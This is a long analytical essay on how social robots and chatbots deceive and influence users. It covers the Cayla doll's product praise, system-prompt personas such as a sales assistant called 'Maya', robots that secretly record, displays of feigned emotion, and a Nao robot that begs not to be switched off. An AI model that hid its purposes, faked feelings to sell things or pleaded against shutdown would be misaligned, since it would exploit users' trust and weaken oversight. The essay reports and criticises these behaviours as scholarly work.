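# Social robots and conversational agents as instruments of deception: persuasion, impersonation and manipulation

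## Social robots, chatbots and why people treat them as persons

People interact with social robots and conversational agents by talking to them or by reading their gestures and faces. They tend to show these machines the manners, trust and affection they have learned to show one another. Whoever builds or runs the machine can use that tendency for purposes that do not always benefit the person in the conversation.

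My Friend Cayla, a talking doll sold in Europe and North America in the mid-2010s, is an early and well-documented case. When a child asked the doll a question, a phone app sent it to speech recognition software, and the doll's speaker played a scripted line or a passage from Wikipedia. The Norwegian Consumer Council found in *#Toyfail* (2016) that the script included praise for commercial products, such as a line about how much Cayla loved the Disney film *The Little Mermaid*. Fortune (2016) reported dozens of phrases about Disney films and theme parks.

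Several companies were involved in delivering that line to the child. Genesis, in Los Angeles, made the doll, which sold for about $70. ToyQuest was responsible for the app and had licensing agreements with Disney and Nickelodeon. Nuance Communications supplied the speech recognition, apparently received recordings of the children's voices, and reserved the right to use what it collected for marketing.

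The developer makes the model or robot, the deployer puts it before the public and sets its instructions, and the user talks to it. Genesis and ToyQuest divided the first two roles between them. There may also be a sponsor, an outside party that pays to have its interests served. It is unclear whether Disney was one. The Norwegian Consumer Council had found licences but not payments for praise, and wrote only that the line "can be a case of marketing within the toy". The Council reported that Germany later banned the doll and two large American retailers dropped it, but the objections were mostly about privacy and a microphone that strangers could connect to, with the film recommendations a side issue.

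A robot's speech can also serve the interests of a state. Santa Clara University's *Bunnies that switch voices, sunflowers that claim to be cacti* recounts how NBC News asked an AI plush toy whether Taiwan is a country. The toy repeatedly lowered its voice and gave the Chinese government's position that the island is an inalienable part of China. The test does not show where this answer originated. It could have come from an official's order, a toymaker's caution, or the underlying model's training text.

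### The machines

A robot is usually defined as a machine with a body, sensors to take in its surroundings and actuators, such as motors, to act on them. A robot vacuum cleaner meets this definition. Nyholm (2023) explains in *Social Robots and Society* that a social robot is one its makers intend to interact with people in interpersonal ways, through speech, touch, gesture or displayed emotion. Social robots vary in how human they look. Paro, a well-known example, looks like a furry baby seal and responds to stroking, Pepper has a stylised human form, and a few androids closely copy a human face.

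A conversational agent is software that holds a dialogue and has no body. People usually call it a chatbot when the dialogue is typed and a voice agent when it is spoken. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, is a conversational agent meant to sustain a personal relationship with the user over months or years. The Autonomy Institute, in *Me Myself and AI* (2025), calls AI companions "digital personas", an apt term because the character is most of the product.

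These categories are based on what a machine's makers intended, but people don't always use it that way. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) covers Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around invented characters. So a good deal of the companionship presumably happens on general-purpose assistants.

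### Personas and system prompts

Cayla's conversation came mostly from a finite list of phrases, whereas a language model, the software behind today's chatbots, builds each reply piece by piece. Its developer first trains it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training, on examples and ratings of good answers, makes it continue a conversation as a helpful assistant would. To reply, the program uses the whole conversation so far to calculate a probability for each possible next piece, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process, a hundred or more times for a paragraph. Nyholm contrasts this with a human speaker, who has plans and desires and can make commitments.

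The text that the model continues begins before the user has typed anything. At the top sits the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions, which the user normally does not see. Suppose a mattress retailer writes there that the assistant is called Maya, that she is warm and a little self-deprecating, that she sleeps badly herself, and that she should steer customers towards the house brand. Every reply is now a continuation of a text that opens with those instructions, so replies in Maya's manner, and to the retailer's purpose, become the likely ones. The name, temperament and bad nights are the persona. Selling the house brand is the goal. Neither takes any programming, and with a different paragraph at the top the same model becomes a grief counsellor or a debt collector. (The deployer's control is not total, because developers also train their models to refuse some instructions.)

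This makes the sponsor harder to find. The Norwegian investigators could point to Cayla's Disney phrases because somebody had scripted them in advance. Maya generates its sales talk during each conversation to suit the customer, so an investigator without access to the system prompt has to infer the goal from many conversations.

### ELIZA

People confided in much cruder software sixty years ago. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that carried on a typed conversation. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, swapped "I" for "you" and "my" for "your", and put the pieces into a template. If someone typed that ELIZA seemed to hate them, the program could return a question about what made them think so, although it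 had no representation of what the words meant. When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum described how people responded to ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and certainly knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he proposed storing the conversations so he could examine them, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. Some psychiatrists thought the program could develop into automated therapy. Weizenbaum was appalled, and wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

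This kind of response is now called the "ELIZA effect", a term that *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) applies to people who thank their chatbots. But the anecdotes don't fully support the word "delusional". The secretary's request is good evidence of how she felt and behaved towards ELIZA, but weak evidence of what she believed it was. A person may want to be alone with a diary, and be furious to find a colleague reading it, without supposing that the diary understands.

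### Are people polite to computers?

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others at Stanford University ran a series of experiments on how people treat computers. They took established findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and tested whether the findings still held. Their approach is known as "computers are social actors". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes it as the view that people apply human social rules to computers even when they know no human is there.

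One such finding concerns politeness. Reeves and Nass (1996) use their own book as an example. If they phone a reader to ask for an opinion of it, the reader will probably be kind, but the same reader may be less kind to a stranger who asks. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people show computers the same courtesy. They chose experienced computer users as participants so that none of them would think it reasonable to be polite to a computer.

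Each participant worked through a tutorial on a computer and then took a test on it. The computer then displayed an evaluation of the participant's performance and a favourable evaluation of its own. For the main measure, participants rated the computer's performance on a series of adjectives. A third of them answered on the same computer, a third on an identical one elsewhere in the room, and a third with pencil and paper.

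Participants who answered on the machine that had taught them rated it clearly higher than either of the other groups did, and their ratings varied less. The result held whether the computer used a recorded voice or only text. Each version had 30 participants, so the groups were small, at about ten people each. The design deals with the objection that people were being considerate to the programmer, because participants were franker on an identical machine across the room, which presumably had the same programmer. When the researchers asked, participants insisted that they had not been polite to a computer and never would be.

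People need little prompting to treat a computer as a person. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave computers a dominant or submissive manner using only a handful of cues. They concluded from an experiment with 48 people that users respond to such a personality as they would to a similar human one.

Other researchers have found limits to how far people treat computers as persons. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) compared how people behaved towards an interviewer presented as human and one presented as a computer. People worked harder to make an impression on the "human", deferring more and trying more to engage or appease it. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, likewise argue from an experiment with typed conversations that people do not treat the two alike. These results are compatible with Nass's, since people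 can be polite to a computer and still be more anxious to please a person. A machine that passes for human may therefore get a stronger response than one that doesn't, which matters to anyone who wants to influence a user.

### Behaving socially and believing in a mind

The politeness experiments support the claim that people behave socially towards machines, but not that they believe machines have minds. The participants were experts who would have dismissed that idea.

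Some people do believe that a chatbot is a person. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the press that the company's language model LaMDA was a sentient person with rights. Most cases are less clear. Among the American companion users, the Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 43% agreed that AI "understands me as a person" and 36% agreed that it cares about their well-being. Taken literally, these answers attribute a mind to AI, but 53% of the same group said AI was not a friend, while 31% said it was and 15% found it "more complicated than that". One respondent explained that AI doesn't care about them but is "good at making me feel like it does". Agreeing that AI "cares about my well-being" could express a considered view about machine minds or something closer to satisfaction with the product, and the survey doesn't distinguish between the two.

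A notice that a voice belongs to a machine may correct the belief that it is human, but it gives no new information to people who already know they are talking to a machine and respond socially anyway.

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something non-human. One common explanation is evolutionary: other people were our ancestors' greatest source of both help and danger, so it was useful to assume that something was a person even on thin evidence. We see faces in car fronts and purposes in the movements of triangles on a screen. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, list three conditions from earlier psychological research under which people anthropomorphise: when knowledge about humans comes most readily to mind, when they want to understand and predict the thing in front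 of them, and when they want company. The researchers also stress that anthropomorphism happens in the user, while humanlikeness is a property of the machine. Discussions of chatbots often lose this distinction, but it matters because designers control only the humanlikeness.

### Which cues matter

The working hypothesis in this research is that language, voice, a face, displayed emotion and attention to the user each prompt a social response, and that a machine with more of these cues prompts a stronger one. There is better evidence that individual cues have an effect than that adding more strengthens it. In the Stanford studies, text alone was enough to make people polite to a machine, so a social response requires neither a voice nor a face. For robots, Nyholm cites research finding that a physical body, movement, gestures and facial expressions all encouraged people to treat the machine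 as a social partner. Nobody has reliably ranked the cues by the strength of their effect.

Memory of the user is the cue that has changed most since the 1990s. The Stanford computers had no information about the person at the keyboard. Many current products save notes about the user and insert them into the text that the model continues, so a chatbot can ask about a job interview the user mentioned last week. One user told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that AI "has learned me" and is "completely aware of who I am". Users also add cues themselves. Among the companion users, 19% had given their bot a name and 16% had assigned it a gender.

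Expressed feeling is the other large change. Babel and colleagues point out that the early experiments studied influence in one direction, from a fairly inert machine to a user who projected things onto it. A companion chatbot produces first-person sentences about its own intentions and emotions, and so encourages the projection. (Whether such sentences deceive anyone is a separate question.)

### How many people use them

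Survey estimates of how many people use chatbots differ, presumably because the questions differ. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% had used a language model in the past week. Of the users they asked, 22% said they had felt manipulated.

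Companion use is harder to count. The Imagining the Digital Future Center estimates that 27% of adult internet users in the United States use AI as a companion, but it counts anyone who used AI "to amuse or entertain themselves". When Rainie and Husser (2026) asked 1,000 of these users follow-up questions in May, 38% said they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone, and 9% said they had used it for romantic chat.

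Using AI as a companion is common among young people in many countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. Those who had were lonelier on average, though Gallup could not say whether loneliness led to chatbot use or the reverse. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that 36% of nine-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds in the United States have used one, but only 11% of teenage users enjoy it "a lot".

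Cayla's successors are also selling well. The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story* puts sales of AI companion toys at about 42 million in a year, in a market worth $3.1 billion, up from $2.31 billion in 2023. Some makers can now profit from a child's affection without a film studio. Common Sense Media (2026) found that some advertise their toys as always-available companions but charge for use beyond 30 hours a month.

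## When a machine's behaviour counts as deception

A companion chatbot may tell its user that it missed her. Whether this deceives her depends on what she comes to believe and on what, if anything, goes on inside the chatbot. It also depends on what counts as deception, and people who study robots disagree about that.

### Intention or effect

Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, points out that this kind of definition is confusing when applied to robots, because a robot may mislead people about whether it has intentions at all. In practice, one has to look at the intentions of the people who built or deployed the machine, which were often innocent.

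The makers of Paro, a robot seal, wanted it to comfort people and remind them of a pet. They did not intend to convince anyone that it was alive. If a woman in a care home comes to believe that Paro is fond of her and frets when she leaves the room, she is mistaken, but under the intention definition nobody has deceived her.

Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, who work on the ethics of robots, think the test should be applied to the person who holds the false belief. If the robot's appearance and behaviour produced that belief, there has been deception, whatever anyone intended. Biologists already use the word this way when they describe the viceroy butterfly, which deceives birds without intending to because it has the markings of another species they avoid. The Sharkeys also point to the baby dolls that care homes give to people with dementia. Some residents take the doll for a real baby,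 try to feed it and give up their bed to it, although the manufacturer only meant to make a toy for children. By the same reasoning, Paro has deceived the woman in the care home.

The effect definition covers harm that the other definition misses, but it also covers many other cases. On this definition, LaMDA deceived Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who thought it was a sentient person, though Google presumably did not intend him to think so. A car would likewise deceive a driver who was convinced that it resented cold mornings. If these cases count as deception, the word no longer implies that anyone did anything wrong. The Sharkeys accept that consequence and judge wrongness separately, by the harm that a deception does to individuals and to society.

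One could also stop calling this behaviour deception. According to *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026), the philosopher Marchegiani thinks humanlike chatbots may not deceive at all if deception requires an intention to mislead. For Marchegiani, the problem is the false beliefs themselves and their effect on a person's autonomy.

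Danaher's definition lies between the two. A robot behaves deceptively when it uses a signal (speech, a gesture, a facial expression) in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and this serves an ulterior end, either the robot's or a third party's. He adapts the definition from Isaac and Bridewell's account of conversation. They observed that people expect different things of different conversations. If a friend asks what you thought of his poem and you reply that he must have put a lot of work into it, you have dodged the question without breaking the rules for talking to friends about their poems.

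The advantage of Danaher's version is that it doesn't require anyone to want the false belief. A company that wants only longer conversations may find that expressions of affection produce them, and keep the expressions without anyone there hoping that users will believe in the affection. This seems a more realistic account of how a commercial chatbot comes to express affection than a plot to mislead.

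### Three kinds of deception

Danaher sorts cases by what the misleading signal is about.

External state deception concerns the world outside the machine. His example is a medical robot that gives patients a false impression of their health to tempt them into treatment they don't need. He thinks robots are not a special case here, because if it would be wrong for a doctor to mislead the patient, it is also wrong to do it through a robot.

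In superficial state deception, the robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. A robot that cries, or says it is worried about you, deceives in this way if it feels no sadness or worry.

In hidden state deception, a robot conceals a capacity or internal state that it has. The standard example, from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski and her colleagues, is a robot that turns its eyes away from a person, as if out of politeness, while a camera elsewhere in its body keeps recording.

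Other writers had grouped the last two as "dishonest anthropomorphism", but Danaher separates them because either can occur without the other. A robot with painted eyes may seem to look at you though it can't see, and a robot with working eyes may look away and still film you. A single sentence can also do both. The doll Cayla said it loved *The Little Mermaid*, a preference it didn't have. If the line was there to sell the film, it also hid a purpose.

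### Does a robot that shows feelings deceive its user?

Critics of emotional robots think that superficial state deception is real deception and usually wrong. Spelled out, their argument goes like this:

1. The robot gives a sign, such as a sigh or an affectionate sentence, that people normally take to express a feeling.
2. The robot has no such feeling.
3. The sign leads the user to believe that it has.
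4. The user has not agreed to a pretence, as a cinema audience has.
5. So the robot, or whoever stands behind it, deceives the user.

Most critics add that this kind of deception harms or demeans people. Few people dispute the first premise, but each of the other steps has opponents.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as settled that today's robots neither mean what they say nor feel anything for the people they talk to. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, whom Danaher quotes, makes the more absolute claim that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love".

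Danaher disagrees. He defends what he calls ethical behaviourism, the view that a machine's observable behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of its inner states when deciding how to treat it. This is a claim about evidence, and he leaves open what feelings are. His main argument is that people are in the same position with one another. His partner can't inspect his feelings for her and has to go by what he does. Some people lack much of the normal quantity of brain tissue and behave much like everyone else, and nobody concludes that their affection is fake. This is a reply to the objection that his partner also knows he is a living creature with a brain.

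On Danaher's view, a robot can still give a false impression. You can check by looking at more of its behaviour, such as whether its gaze follows you round the room or whether it can describe your clothes. Danaher asks that the behaviour be consistent, so a robot that professes affection and then acts against its user's interests fails. He also asks how complete the behaviour is, but he thinks a robot that does only some of the things friends do has unsophisticated affection rather than false affection. Behaviour that passes these tests isn't deceptive merely because it comes from a robot.

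The weak point in Danaher's argument is that people often know how a machine came to display an emotion, which they don't know about each other. When Maya, the mattress retailer's assistant, says that she sleeps badly too, the retailer's system prompt fully explains the sentence. She would have said just as fluently that she sleeps well if the retailer had written that instead. We don't normally have such an alternative explanation for a partner's tenderness, and when we do, as with an actor, we discount the display. The case is less clear for emotional sentences that nobody requested, but a language model learned to produce those from human writing, so they are also poor evidence of feeling. Danaher's argument supports some uncertainty about what machines feel, but it doesn't justify a seller advertising "real emotions", a phrase the Sharkeys found in descriptions of a small toy robot called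 Cozmo.

Many users evidently don't believe that the machine has an inner life. Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, knew that ELIZA was a computer program. Damiano and Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, argue that emotional cues set off a quick reaction that doesn't require any belief about the machine's inner life, so a person can respond to a robot's sad face without holding a false belief.

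In *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (2020), the Bristol researchers van Maris, Zook and colleagues tried to test this with residents of two retirement villages. They recruited 17 people and analysed the results of 14, aged 61 to 90. Each met a Pepper robot eight times over four weeks, for five to eight minutes at a time, and heard it talk about the Seven Wonders of the World. Ten had four sessions with an "emotive" Pepper and four with a neutral one, in varying order, and the other four met only the neutral version. The emotive version spoke in a higher voice, faster and with larger gestures when the material was happy, and did the reverse when it was sad.

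The ten who had met the emotive Pepper rated it as more of a social presence than the control group did, and agreed more with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper". But the ten people's ratings after the emotive sessions did not differ significantly from their ratings after the neutral ones on any measure. The differences between groups are weak evidence, because they were only just significant (p = 0.046 and p = 0.04), the control group had only four people, and many other measures showed no significant difference.

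At the end of the study, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked participants whether Pepper had engaged in it. Three of the 14 (21%) said yes, and all three found it acceptable because the robot would otherwise have been too machinelike to enjoy. Most of the others said they knew it was a machine. One called it "a distraction for when you are lonely". Two of the three who called Pepper deceptive were the only participants who had become highly attached to it. With so few participants, this may be chance, but it doesn't suggest that recognising a display of emotion as deceptive protects a person from its effects.

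So the study gives modest support to the claim that users are not fooled, but only for a gentle display in what amounted to a short lecture. One would also expect these participants not to be fooled, because the analysis left out two volunteers with low scores on a cognitive test, and 13 of the 14 who remained had a partner and said they weren't lonely. Van Maris and colleagues also inferred deception from ratings such as social presence, but a person can find a robot good company without believing anything untrue about it.

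The premise holds best for people who can't easily check what they are seeing. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) discusses NAO, a small humanoid robot used with autistic children. It accepts Danaher's view that hidden state deception is the most likely to harm a child, but adds that superficial state deception may be worse for children than for adults. Over many sessions, a robot may teach a child that they are forming a relationship, even though the robot can't form one.

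**Is it only fiction?** In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2011), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh notes that people don't object to films in which bears and rabbits talk about their feelings. He asks why an artificial origin should count against a robot's emotions when we happily respond to those of animated characters. Another common comparison is a magic show, where the audience knows that the magician hasn't sawn anyone in half and still enjoys the illusion.

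Carli, in *Social robotics and deception*, replies that pretending is different from believing. A child imagines a teddy bear's feelings and can stop. A social robot is designed to give cues of feeling, and it keeps giving them whether or not the user is pretending. Some designers make a robot clumsy on purpose, because people see mistakes as human and warm to a machine that seems to need help. Unlike a social robot, a film has a beginning and an end, shows everyone the same thing, and doesn't respond to the viewer. The comparison with cinema works for users who know that they are watching a performance and can leave it, which is true of many adults using a chatbot but few people with advanced dementia.

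Coeckelbergh quotes a version of the objection that is harder to answer, from Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow, who were writing about robots in the care of old people. They argue that it is "these delusions that cause people to feel loved or cared for". If they are right, the defence from fiction fails where the robot does most good, because someone who treated the affection as a story wouldn't get the benefit. But if a person can take comfort from Paro while knowing what it is, the comfort doesn't need deception. Pepper's hosts lean towards this second possibility, though they were neither ill nor alone.

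Coeckelbergh thinks most people would allow some deception of very young children or people with cognitive impairments for their own good. Van Maris and colleagues compare such deception to a placebo. Matthias goes further in *Robot lies in health care* (2015). He uses an analysis of trust and autonomy to set out four conditions under which a robot may deceive its user, and holds that in some cases it morally should.

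This bears on whether the deception is wrong, not on whether the display is deceptive. A benefit helps justify the deception only if it goes to the person who holds the false belief. Coeckelbergh himself objects to care homes using robots to reduce human contact. He also advises designers who want people's trust to avoid robots that provoke the charge of deception, even though he thinks the charge rests on questionable assumptions.

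The argument from displayed feelings therefore succeeds for some users and fails for others. It needs a person who really does form the belief, outside any understood pretence. An adult who says goodnight to a chatbot and knows perfectly well what it is has not been fooled, although whoever runs the chatbot may still be able to exploit the habit. (Influence that needs no falsehood is a matter of manipulation more than of deception.)

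### Hidden purposes as betrayal

Danaher is much harsher about hidden state deception. He doubts that a company collecting data for marketing could justify concealment even under a general rule that permits it only when it serves some greater good. But he thinks social robots call for a stricter rule, which he draws from the philosopher Avishai Margalit's account of betrayal.

Margalit distinguishes thin relations from thick ones. Buying a sandwich is a thin relation, which has a few rules and ends with the purchase. Family and friendship are thick relations, held together by a shared past, a sense of belonging and a common story, and they bring duties of loyalty that a contract doesn't. Betrayal dissolves these bonds by giving someone good reason to re-evaluate what the relationship meant. It typically involves a third party, as when a husband has an affair.

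Danaher argues that people can have thick relations with some robots. Manufacturers market companion robots for this role, and a robot that shares someone's days and reacts to their jokes can form the same bond. If the robot also secretly passes what that person says to an advertiser, the advertiser is the third party and the concealment is a betrayal. That would explain why spying through a companion seems worse than spying through a website. The manufacturer can't defend the robot as loyal to the company, since the relationship was with the user.

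He finds it ironic that the argument works only if superficial displays are not deceptive in themselves. If the friendship was fake all along, he says, we cannot explain the special harm of betraying it.

Betrayal seems possible even when the relationship was never real. If a woman's fiancé was a swindler from the first day, she never had a real engagement, but few people would deny that he betrayed her, because her trust was real and he abused it. Someone who agrees with Turkle that robots feel nothing can therefore still say that a spying companion betrays its user, provided that the betrayer is the company that invited the trust. This also avoids the question of whether a robot can be loyal. Danaher mentions a similar idea in law, the fiduciary duty that a lawyer owes a client, but notes that such duties currently cover few of the relationships in which people use robots.

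Consent in the small print doesn't obviously solve the problem. When iRobot was testing new software on its Roomba vacuum cleaners, the machines captured images of people at home, including young children and people on the toilet. Contractors labelled the images, some of which ended up in social media groups. The company confirmed that the people in the pictures had accepted the recording in their user agreements.

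### What people condemn and excuse

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) studied how the public judges Danaher's three kinds of robot deception. They recruited participants online, gave each one a short written story to judge, and obtained usable responses from 498 people.

In the story about external state deception, a robot helps look after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband, who died about three years ago, will be home, and the robot tells her he will be home soon. In the story about hidden state deception, a guest in a holiday rental sees a robot housekeeper that appears only to clean but is secretly filming. In the story about superficial state deception, a robot in a home goods shop helps a worker called Anita carry a couch, and says that it will be sore tomorrow and that they aren't paid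 enough. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to take its place.

| | Husband "home soon" | Robot complains of soreness | Housekeeper films guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (−100 to +100) | +22.7 | −39.3 | −74.6 |
| Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 60.4 | 78.3 |
| Answered "yes, deceptive" | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gave one of the common justifications | 58% | 27% | 24% |

People judge whether something is deceptive separately from whether it is wrong. They found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the complaint about soreness, but approved of only the lie. Those who excused it said that it spared her pain or prevented harm. Those who excused the shop robot usually said that it was trying to bond with its colleagues, and those who excused the housekeeper usually said that the owner wanted security or a check on the cleaning.

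Rosero and colleagues had expected more people to be unsure about the soreness story, given how much scholars argue over displayed feelings. It didn't happen: 38 were unsure about it, the same number as for the lie to Maria, and 32 were unsure about the filming. A majority simply called the robot's complaint deceptive, which goes against Danaher's view that such displays mostly aren't. (A news account of the study, Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, has most participants declaring the filming unjustifiable. The paper's count is 58 out of 161.)

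The results can't be used to rank the three kinds of deception, because each kind appeared in a single story and the stories differ in almost everything else. The lie to Maria benefits her, while the complaint about soreness leaves a colleague to deal with a heavy couch. A hidden camera in a rented house would appal people even if it were in a smoke alarm rather than a robot. The order might well have changed if the robot had expressed sympathy to a grieving customer or lied to Maria about her medical bill. The researchers themselves call for several stories of each kind.

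Vignettes are also limited because the reader knows from the start that Maria's husband is dead and that the camera is running, and so judges the deception as an outsider. It takes an experiment with a real machine to learn how people feel when they find out afterwards that they were deceived, or whether they would notice at all. Rosero told Brewer Gillham that vignettes supply baseline findings that such experiments can confirm or contradict.

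### Who is responsible

Participants in Rosero's study differed over whom to blame. Of those who read about the secret filming, 111 named the owner or manager of the house as a deceiver and 16 named the programmer or maker. About three-quarters of those who read the other two stories named nobody besides the robot.

*Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) explains a set of rules that a group of British researchers drafted in 2010. The rules apply to the people who design, sell and use robots, because a robot is a tool and "humans, not robots, are responsible agents". Blaming the robot alone leaves no one to answer for what happened. Under the fourth principle, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and their machine nature should be transparent.

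The group found this rule the hardest to phrase, and worded it narrowly. It forbids deceptive design that exploits vulnerable people, but allows a robot to give an impression of real intelligence and describes this as sometimes desirable. The group worried that a manufacturer might wait until an owner was attached to a robot toy, then claim that the toy had needs that cost money to meet. Paro is acceptable on this reading. It is less clear how the rule applies to a healthy, solitary man of forty who pays each month because his companion chatbot says it would be lonely without him, since he is vulnerable to the chatbot and perhaps to nothing else. The principles are guidance, not law, though a British Standard on the ethical design of robots incorporates them.

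Boden and colleagues wanted anyone who deals with a robot to be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what it is and perhaps what it is for. They suggested a public register, like the one for cars, that would name the person responsible for each machine. They also expected designers and users to share the blame in some cases.

How responsibility for the deception should be shared depends on who could have foreseen the false belief. Manufacturers sometimes say that users are responsible, since people will talk to anything. Carli answers that users may have this tendency, but designers choose to give machines humanlike features and have the expertise to foresee and correct the effects, even if they don't intend to mislead anyone. The Sharkeys would go further and put the burden of proof on makers and sellers. Before selling a robot for use with small children or frail old people, a company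 would have to produce evidence that it does no psychological harm, much as a drug company must.

If deception is defined by intention, it can be hard to prove, but language models sometimes make this easier. A deployer who wants a chatbot to claim sleepless nights, or to hide that it is selling something, usually has to write that in the system prompt, and an investigator who obtains the prompt can read the intention there. Intention is harder to prove when the prompt contains no such instruction and the chatbot professes affection anyway, because its developer trained it on replies that people rated highly. Nobody instructed it to mislead, so the case against the developer has to rest on what the company could have foreseen and what it did once users began to believe the chatbot.

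## How emotional attachment gives a machine influence

People who know what a machine is can still grow attached to it, and the attachment may make them easier to influence. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz described this danger when home robots were mostly Roomba vacuum cleaners and Aibo robot dogs. He called the attachment a "unidirectional emotional bond", a term later researchers have kept.

### Scheutz's argument

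Scheutz, in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, argues that people's attachment to robots starts with the robots' autonomy. A robot that learns from experience and chooses its next action looks like an agent, and people who live with it start to treat it as one. They can then become attached to it through personal interaction. The attachment is one-sided because the robot has no feelings.

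Human emotions evolved among creatures that shared them. A woman who is fond of her neighbour gives him some power to take advantage of her, but his empathy and guilt normally hold him back. A robot has no empathy or guilt to restrain it. Scheutz imagines a hacker who takes over a household robot and uses it to recommend products to its owner. She buys them because she trusts the robot, which "will most likely not be capable of feeling bad about it".

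A manufacturer can use this influence without a hacker's help, because it already controls its machines and can change what they recommend with a software update or, for a chatbot, a new paragraph in the system prompt.

Con artists exploited people's affections long before there were robots, and behind every robot is somebody who can feel guilty. But that person never has to meet the robot's owner. A salesman who befriends a widow to sell her insurance has to sit in her kitchen, and some salesmen can't bring themselves to do it. A robot can befriend customers for him in thousands of homes at once.

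Scheutz's remedy was to give robots emotional processes, so that they would have feelings about themselves and others. Even if engineers managed this, the remedy would work only if the company left the robot's guilt switched on even when that guilt reduced sales. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), which Scheutz co-wrote, credited attachment with making robots more acceptable and better companions. It recommended rethinking people's relationships with robots to keep those benefits and reduce the risks.

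The argument rests on the empirical premise that attachment to a machine makes people more likely to do what it suggests. People certainly get attached to machines and comply with their requests, but it is harder to show that the attachment causes the compliance.

### How attached people become

Psychologists first developed attachment theory to describe infants and their caregivers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) applies it to companion chatbots. Someone who is attached to another tries to stay close to them, suffers when separated from them, turns to them for comfort, and draws enough security from the relationship to get on with the rest of life. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four signs, though he considers the evidence for the last one tentative.

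Much of the evidence comes from studies he ran with colleagues. Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship on the list. Asked how much they would mourn various losses, Replika users ranked their companion above apps, cars and game characters, and below only a pet. These users had chosen a companion app and stayed with it, so their answers don't show how the average person would feel after a month with one.

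Users' behaviour points the same way. In 2023 Replika's owner removed the chatbot's ability to hold erotic conversations. *Knowledge Isn't Power*, which discusses the case at length, reports an outcry so severe that the company posted information about suicide prevention. It later restored the feature to users whose relationships predated the change. (Here attachment also gave the users some power over the company.)

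People will also look after a machine that appears to need them. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, gives the example of the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996 whose digital creature died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew that the creature wasn't sentient and fed it anyway. De Freitas thinks companion chatbots are unusual because a user who wants to leave has to give up a source of comfort and also abandon someone who seems to be in distress. He predicts that displays of distress will work better on users who are more attached.

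### What people do when a robot asks

In most experiments with physical robots, the participants have only just met the machine. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week's activities and playing a question game with the small humanoid robot Nao. A hidden experimenter chose the robot's responses. A voice on a loudspeaker then told the participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao cried out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of the dark.

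Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched it off despite the plea took an average of 10 seconds to press the button, while those who heard no plea took 4.7 seconds.

The experiment also varied how friendly the robot was. Nao joked with some participants about a pizza as big as itself and said it was looking forward to its birthday, while with others it simply recorded their answers. People liked the friendly version better, and this was associated with somewhat more stress after the decision, but they were not significantly more likely to leave it on. People who had met the businesslike robot and then heard it beg hesitated longest, 14 seconds on average, perhaps because they weren't expecting the plea. These results don't refute Scheutz, since ten minutes of small talk hardly creates a bond, but they do show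 that a robot's plea can work on someone who has only just met it.

The request was also easy to grant. Some participants said they felt sorry for Nao or didn't want to act against its will, while others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of pressing the wrong thing.

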